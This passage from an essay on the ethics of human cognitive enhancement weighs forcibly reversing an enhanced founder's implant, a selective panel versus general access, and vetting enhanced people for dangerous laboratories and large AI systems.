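The hardest case is reversing the founder's enhancement when she wants to keep it. Some people with bipolar disorder sign statements asking doctors to treat them during a future manic episode, even if they refuse at the time. The usual justification is that mania will impair their judgement. That justification doesn't apply to the founder, who may reason better than everyone who wants to overrule her.

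Her earlier agreement carries some weight, but protecting other people is the better justification. Even then, societies normally restrain dangerous adults of sound mind without operating on their brains. Reversal might also fail to restore her old values, especially after years with an implant. If the only evidence is a failed test, her values may well not have changed.

The panel can reasonably refuse another step at any time, because nobody has a right to more enhancement. It could also suspend her authority on suspicion alone, for a fixed period. The nuclear program does this for up to three months at a time and a year in total, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Reversing her enhancement against her will seems defensible only if a court finds that she has committed or prepared one of the acts on the panel's list of failures,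 and that no lesser restraint would protect people. Even then, the court might do better to let her choose between reversal and confinement.

### Should a panel choose at all?

All of this assumes that a panel controls who receives the enhancement. Benson-Tilsen thinks such control is largely infeasible and ethically fraught, and that access should be general.

He thinks withholding a method that works would cause conflict, and he also sees a moral duty to share it. Both reasons for sharing are strongest for changes made before birth, because a panel that withheld them would have to forbid parents from using a more powerful version of the embryo screening they can already buy. He accepts that the method may be expensive at first, before access becomes equal.

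General access could also keep enhanced people from becoming a separate class. If millions of parents used enhancement, he argues, the children would vary so much in ability and background that no clear line would divide them from everyone else. One critic replied that inventors don't control how societies use a technology. The critic expected that if Bulgarians adopted enhancement and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferiors. That could happen, but a small group chosen for its superior intelligence and virtue seems at least as likely to look down on others.

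The argument for a small group is that a panel can examine 20 people closely, enhance them slowly and watch what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "crack team" in one passage but say in another that the plan might need a large number of researchers. It would be difficult to assemble a group that is both large and highly selected. Selecting 1,000 researchers from the top 1 per cent on a test of kindness would take 100,000 brilliant volunteers. With fewer volunteers, the panel would have to lower its standard.

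If enhancement were generally available, it would no longer be possible to verify individuals in advance. If a million people received strong enhancement and one in a thousand drifted harmfully, there would be 1,000 such people, most of them without a baseline. If one person in a hundred is callous to begin with, that adds about 10,000 more.

In exchange, researchers would learn far more about enhancement. A pilot of 20 people can't reveal a danger that affects one in a thousand, but a million cases could, if researchers had a way to recognise it. Many more people would also be able to follow an enhanced scientist's work and object to it. These benefits would come too late to guide the first decisions, and a large number of well-meaning enhanced people might not be able to stop one who had made a deadly virus.

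A society that let anyone become more intelligent could still vet people for particular jobs, as the nuclear program vets those who work with the weapons. A panel might choose who could enter the most dangerous laboratories or run the largest AI systems.

That would work best where the danger depends on a building or machine that inspectors can find. Benson-Tilsen points out that large AI training runs need big data centres, which governments can detect, while more theoretical AI research needs little besides ordinary computers and conversation. Someone whom no panel had examined could therefore do that research at home. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up this theoretical work more than many other kinds of research.
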